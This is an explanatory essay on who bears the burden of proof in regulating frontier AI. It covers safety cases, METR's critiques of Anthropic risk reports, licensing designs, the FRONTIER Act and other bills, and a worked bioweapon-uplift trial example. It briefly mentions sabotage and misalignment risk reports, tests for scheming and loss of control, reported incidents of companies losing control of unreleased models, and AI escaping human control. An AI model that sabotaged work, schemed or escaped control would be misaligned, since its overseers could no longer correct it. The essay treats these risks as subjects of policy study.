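A drug trial is informative because its participants resemble the patients who will later take the drug. AI has no such stable population, because users keep finding new purposes for a model and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. A comparison group can also be hard to find. METR had measured how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly choosing which tasks they could use it for. In February, METR (2026) called this method unreliable because developers were declining to take part or leaving some of their work out of the study.

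AI products also change after they are tested. A pill approved today will contain the same molecule next year, whereas Anthropic's tests of its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026 covered three generations of filters. Evidence about one generation may not apply to the next. A developer can partly address this by stating in advance which changes its safety case allows. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company meant its argument to also cover future models that stayed within a stated scope. This works for small updates but not for a model with important new abilities.

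Reactor engineers can also combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, and compare the result with published safety goals. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI model, and governments haven't agreed on a limit. Developers describe the risk in words instead. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the UK test. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution was sensible, but a regulator couldn't enforce a limit without knowing what probability separates the two ratings.

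AI differs from aviation and nuclear power in degree. Boeing's precise-looking calculations for the 737 MAX relied on an untested assumption about how pilots would react, and a new type of reactor doesn't have a long operating record either. Still, an AI developer today couldn't honestly claim a catastrophe risk below one in a million, because the number would be mostly guesswork. The developer could make a narrower claim, for example that a model can't give novices significant help with weapons, or that a defined group of customers can use it safely under close supervision.

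### What a structured argument is still good for

Writing the argument down lets other people find the weak step. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then the company's best models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show what the models were unable to do. METR found that the report's conclusion about the models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

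In May, METR (2026) criticized the report for using too small a sample, asking questions that were too coarse, and counting one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the report ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but called the evidence in the report inadequate.

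A reader who saw only the words "very low" couldn't have found any of these problems. METR could also suggest fixes, such as a larger survey with more detailed answers, and measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. A developer who can't prove a model is safe can still learn from such a review which test to run next.

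Whether a developer runs the test depends on what it loses by skipping it. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, and METR's verdict in May did not affect the model's sales. A drug company that receives a similar list of deficiencies can't sell its product until it supplies the missing evidence.

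## How would proposals to license advanced AI divide the burden?

A licence would require an AI developer to show safety, as a drug company must. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. Most proposals from companies and legislators since then have been weaker. The US executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release instead of 30.

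### Licences for release and for training

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out the best-known early design in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Under a deployment licence, a developer could not release a frontier model widely until it had shown that it met safety standards. These would cover risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and monitoring afterwards. A development licence would apply before training, and might require protection against theft and an assessment of what the new model could do. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

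The developer would bear the burden of persuasion under both licences. Like an aircraft manufacturer, it would have to prove compliance with standards, which is easier than proving safety directly. A dangerous model could therefore qualify if the standards overlooked the danger.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes two approval gates for the largest AI projects only. A developer would need permission to start a large training run and again to deploy the finished model, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after that. At the first gate there is no model to test, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, forecasts and the company's security plans. Salvador identifies five difficulties:

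- developers might deploy models without permission;
- somebody has to specify what makes a model ready for deployment;
- experiments on models have to be reliable;
- the regulator has to filter out safe models before they enter the process;
- the process must not cost too much.

Missing standards and unreliable tests are the most serious problems for the burden of proof. A developer can't meet a standard that nobody has written, and unreliable tests can fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one.

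### Theft and internal use

A licence required only for release does not cover what happens before then. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its developer deploys it, and that companies often use models internally or give them to small groups first. Companies may never sell some models because they earn more by using them themselves. If a quarter of a model's total risk arises before release, a perfect release licence can remove at most the other three quarters.

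Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment.

A development licence would cover the period before a model is released, but the regulator would have to judge a danger that may not exist yet. One compromise is for the regulator to license a company's security and working practices before training, then assess the model's abilities once it can be tested.

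### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and making a government licence depend on the results. It gives several reasons why a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. Carpenter, a political scientist, has studied the FDA for decades and co-wrote the research linking approval deadlines to later safety problems.

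One problem with licensing is that it isn't clear what the product is. An AI developer might ask for approval of the model's weights, or of a chatbot that combines those weights with filters and tools. Customers may then train the model further. The regulator would never finish if every change needed a new approval, but without any new approvals, the product in use could soon differ from the one approved.

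Advanced AI also involves deep uncertainty. Drug trials estimate how often known kinds of harm occur, but nobody can list all the ways an advanced model might cause a disaster, let alone give each a probability. A model can harm people who never use it, for example by helping one person start an epidemic, and a test on 3,000 ordinary users would probably not include that person.

A drug application comes from one applicant, who controls the evidence. With advanced AI, different companies may train a model, host it, adapt it and build products with it. The developer may have to answer for uses it can't observe, while a company that creates a danger by adding a new tool may know little about the underlying model.

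Carpenter and Ezell still see approval regulation, in which permission depends on experiments, as a possible goal. They would use lighter forms of AI regulation to learn what a regulator should ask for and how to test it. This is sensible as long as the lighter rules produce evidence.

### Delay and market power

Critics of licensing argue that it would withhold useful models and protect the companies that can afford it. A review as long as the FDA's, which takes six to ten months, would use up much of the time before a frontier model is replaced by its successor. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer, will be safe in every use. He concludes that strict licensing would concentrate the technology in a few hands, and he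 proposes regulating its uses instead.

Delaying a new model for review usually deprives the public of only part of its benefit, because people can keep using its approved predecessor. If the new model is 20% more useful, a six-month review means people go without that extra 20% for six months. The loss is much greater when the new model can do something valuable that the old one can't, such as finding a treatment or repairing a software flaw before attackers exploit it. A regulator could reduce this loss by letting some people use the model under supervision during the review.

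The point about large companies is harder to answer, because testing costs fall hardest on small developers, as they do with chemicals. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and Salvador would license only the largest projects. Neither remedy deals with Howard's objection that a few approved companies would control the most powerful models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. That is a good reason to examine a company's proposal closely, but a rule can favour the company that proposed it and still reduce risk.

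Thresholds can also exempt the wrong companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The next tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier with much smaller developers. Officials could raise these thresholds, and the one for computing power, but could not lower them, even if cheaper models became dangerous.

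### Tests that can't stop a release

Many recent proposals require tests without requiring a model to pass them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan for the US Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying such a model unless they took part. Developers would therefore bear a burden of production, but they would not have to convince the department that their models were safe.

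The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, in which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The 1938 drug law had a similar rule, but the FDA could stop a drug by objecting before the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. It considers liability for severe harm both the backstop and the hardest part to settle.

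OpenAI's call for legislation in September 2026 may go further. According to Stanciuc, it includes common testing rules, independent assessment, incident reports and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The word "gate" suggests that a model has to pass, but the effect depends on who judges the result and whether an inconclusive result blocks deployment.

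### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan proposed a revision in November. Under the July text, large developers would write and publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check each year whether they followed it.

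Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the size and probability of both. The developer would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the answer. But the developer wouldn't need a favourable opinion before releasing a model.

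The verifier would also bear a burden of proof. If a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, the verifier would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives it a reason to report doubts. Lawsuits would pose little risk to the verifier, however, because an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

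A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in this order:

1. A provisional order would take effect at once, based on a preliminary judgment, and last up to 45 days.
2. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
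3. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order" at the hearing. The bill itself requires "adequate evidence" to support the order, but its definitions section doesn't define the phrase. In federal contracting rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a weaker standard than more probable than not. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing, so the government would be judging its own case.

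If a developer challenged a final order in court, the burden would shift to the developer to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

These procedures would still protect companies better than the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. The Institute for Law & AI criticises that order for relying on ad hoc powers and denying the company due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure.

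The bill also tries to define the product. An emergency order would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by making a small change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel makes the Secretary's burden of proof harder to meet, because a company's employees may have evidence that no outsider can get.

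### The Senate draft and other emergency powers

Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

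Proving that a developer took reasonable steps requires less than proving that a model is safe. A developer could take reasonable care by testing a model competently and still be unsure what it can do. The negotiators also had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that no text had been published by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

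House members have proposed other approaches. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it. This would make post-market control more effective, though not for copies outside the developer's control. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

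### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that under the bill, a release could be blocked only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control.

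The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's, and both put the burden of persuasion on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model first and argue the case afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. A judge is more independent than a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, but a fast-moving danger could cause harm before the judge ruled. The draft also would not require the evaluators who check models to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

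### Who sets the standard and checks the evidence?

A developer that writes its own standard can lighten its own burden of proof. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September therefore want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Government agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. The levels would give developers a more definite target than "acceptable" or "reasonable", though agencies would still have to decide how to classify a model whose test results were unclear.

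The proposals also disagree about who should do the checking. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the work at first, because an independent private market doesn't exist yet, and hand it over gradually if one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster as well as more independent. A private verifier that depends on one of five possible customers for its income has a reason to judge that customer leniently. A government team would avoid that conflict, but it would have to compete with the laboratories for experts.

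### Limits on capability and a ban on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal would give a developer the burden of persuasion only when it sought to pass a limit, much as a licence would, but through an agreement among companies.

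Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower figure. Perplexity is precise and takes little computing to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can make a weapon or will obey instructions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. If he is right, a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

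The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) goes furthest. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Those who want to build superintelligence would have to persuade both scientists and the public before they had a system to test.

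This is the heaviest burden in any of the proposals, and it may be impossible to meet if the decisive evidence can come only from building the system. Supporters can answer that research on weaker models might provide enough evidence, and that people shouldn't have to risk their lives so that a developer can gather data. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, so a law based on it would have to.

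| Proposal | Who must produce evidence? | Who must persuade? | How strongly? | What is allowed meanwhile? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | Developer | Developer | Compliance with safety standards | Training, but no wide release | Licensing authority |
| Two gates (Salvador) | Developer | Developer | Requirements that a regulator would have to write | No large training run before the first gate, no release before the second | Regulator |
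| Senate draft | Developer, if the Commerce Secretary asks | Unsettled | Reasonable precautions by the developer; the test for blocking is unsettled | Release, unless the government blocks it | Government, with a challenge in court |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer and its verifier, then the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, at the hearing | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | Release, unless the Secretary orders a pause | Commerce Secretary, with limited court review |
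| Anthropic's draft | Government, to obtain an order | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release | Court |
| OpenAI's September call | Developer | Unclear | Unclear | No deployment before the evaluation | Unclear |
| Capability limits (Altman and Brockman) | Developer | Developer, to pass a limit | Adequate safeguards | Work below the limit | Unclear, though companies would agree on the limits |
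| Ban on superintelligence | Those who want to build it | Those who want to build it | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | No development | No named authority |

### One inconclusive test

Suppose a developer has trained a model that might be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. To test this, the developer asks 40 novices to make a harmless stand-in. Three of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who have only a search engine.

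The trial doesn't show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. If the model gave no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 30% of the time. But the 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 31, so the trial doesn't rule out a large increase either.

| Proposal | May the developer release the model? | Who must act to change that? |
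|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence | No, if the standards require it to rule out substantial help | The developer, with better evidence or stronger safeguards |
| Two gates | No, on the same condition, although the first gate allowed the training | The developer |
| Senate draft | Yes, unless the government blocks it | The government, and then the developer in court |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, unless the Commerce Secretary orders a pause | The Secretary, who needs adequate evidence to keep a pause in place |
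| Anthropic's draft | Yes | The government, by convincing a court |
| OpenAI's September call | Yes if the developer only has to run the test, no if the model has to pass | The government in the first case, the developer in the second |
| Capability limits | Yes below the agreed limit, no above it without adequate safeguards | The other companies below the limit, by agreeing to lower it, and the developer above it |
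| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, because the ban covers only superintelligence | Those who want a wider ban |

The answer for the FRONTIER Act is less certain than it appears in the table. The Secretary has to show a "foreseeable and material risk", but doesn't have to show that the model definitely has the ability. If experts thought there was a 10% chance that the model could help novices make a weapon, the Secretary might argue that this chance was itself a material risk, and that it was present as soon as the model was on sale. The Secretary could use a provisional order to stop sales on that basis for up to 45 days. If the Secretary then couldn't justify a final order, the pause would end, and the Secretary couldn't impose another on substantially the same facts.

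If a licence is required, the developer can either show that its safeguards would stop misuse even if the model has the ability, or run a larger trial. A trial with about 140 novices in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. If both groups succeeded 5% of the time, the result would still be compatible with a rise of about five percentage points, so the licensing standard would have to specify whether that was small enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could already sell the model, so it would have much less reason to pay for the larger trial.
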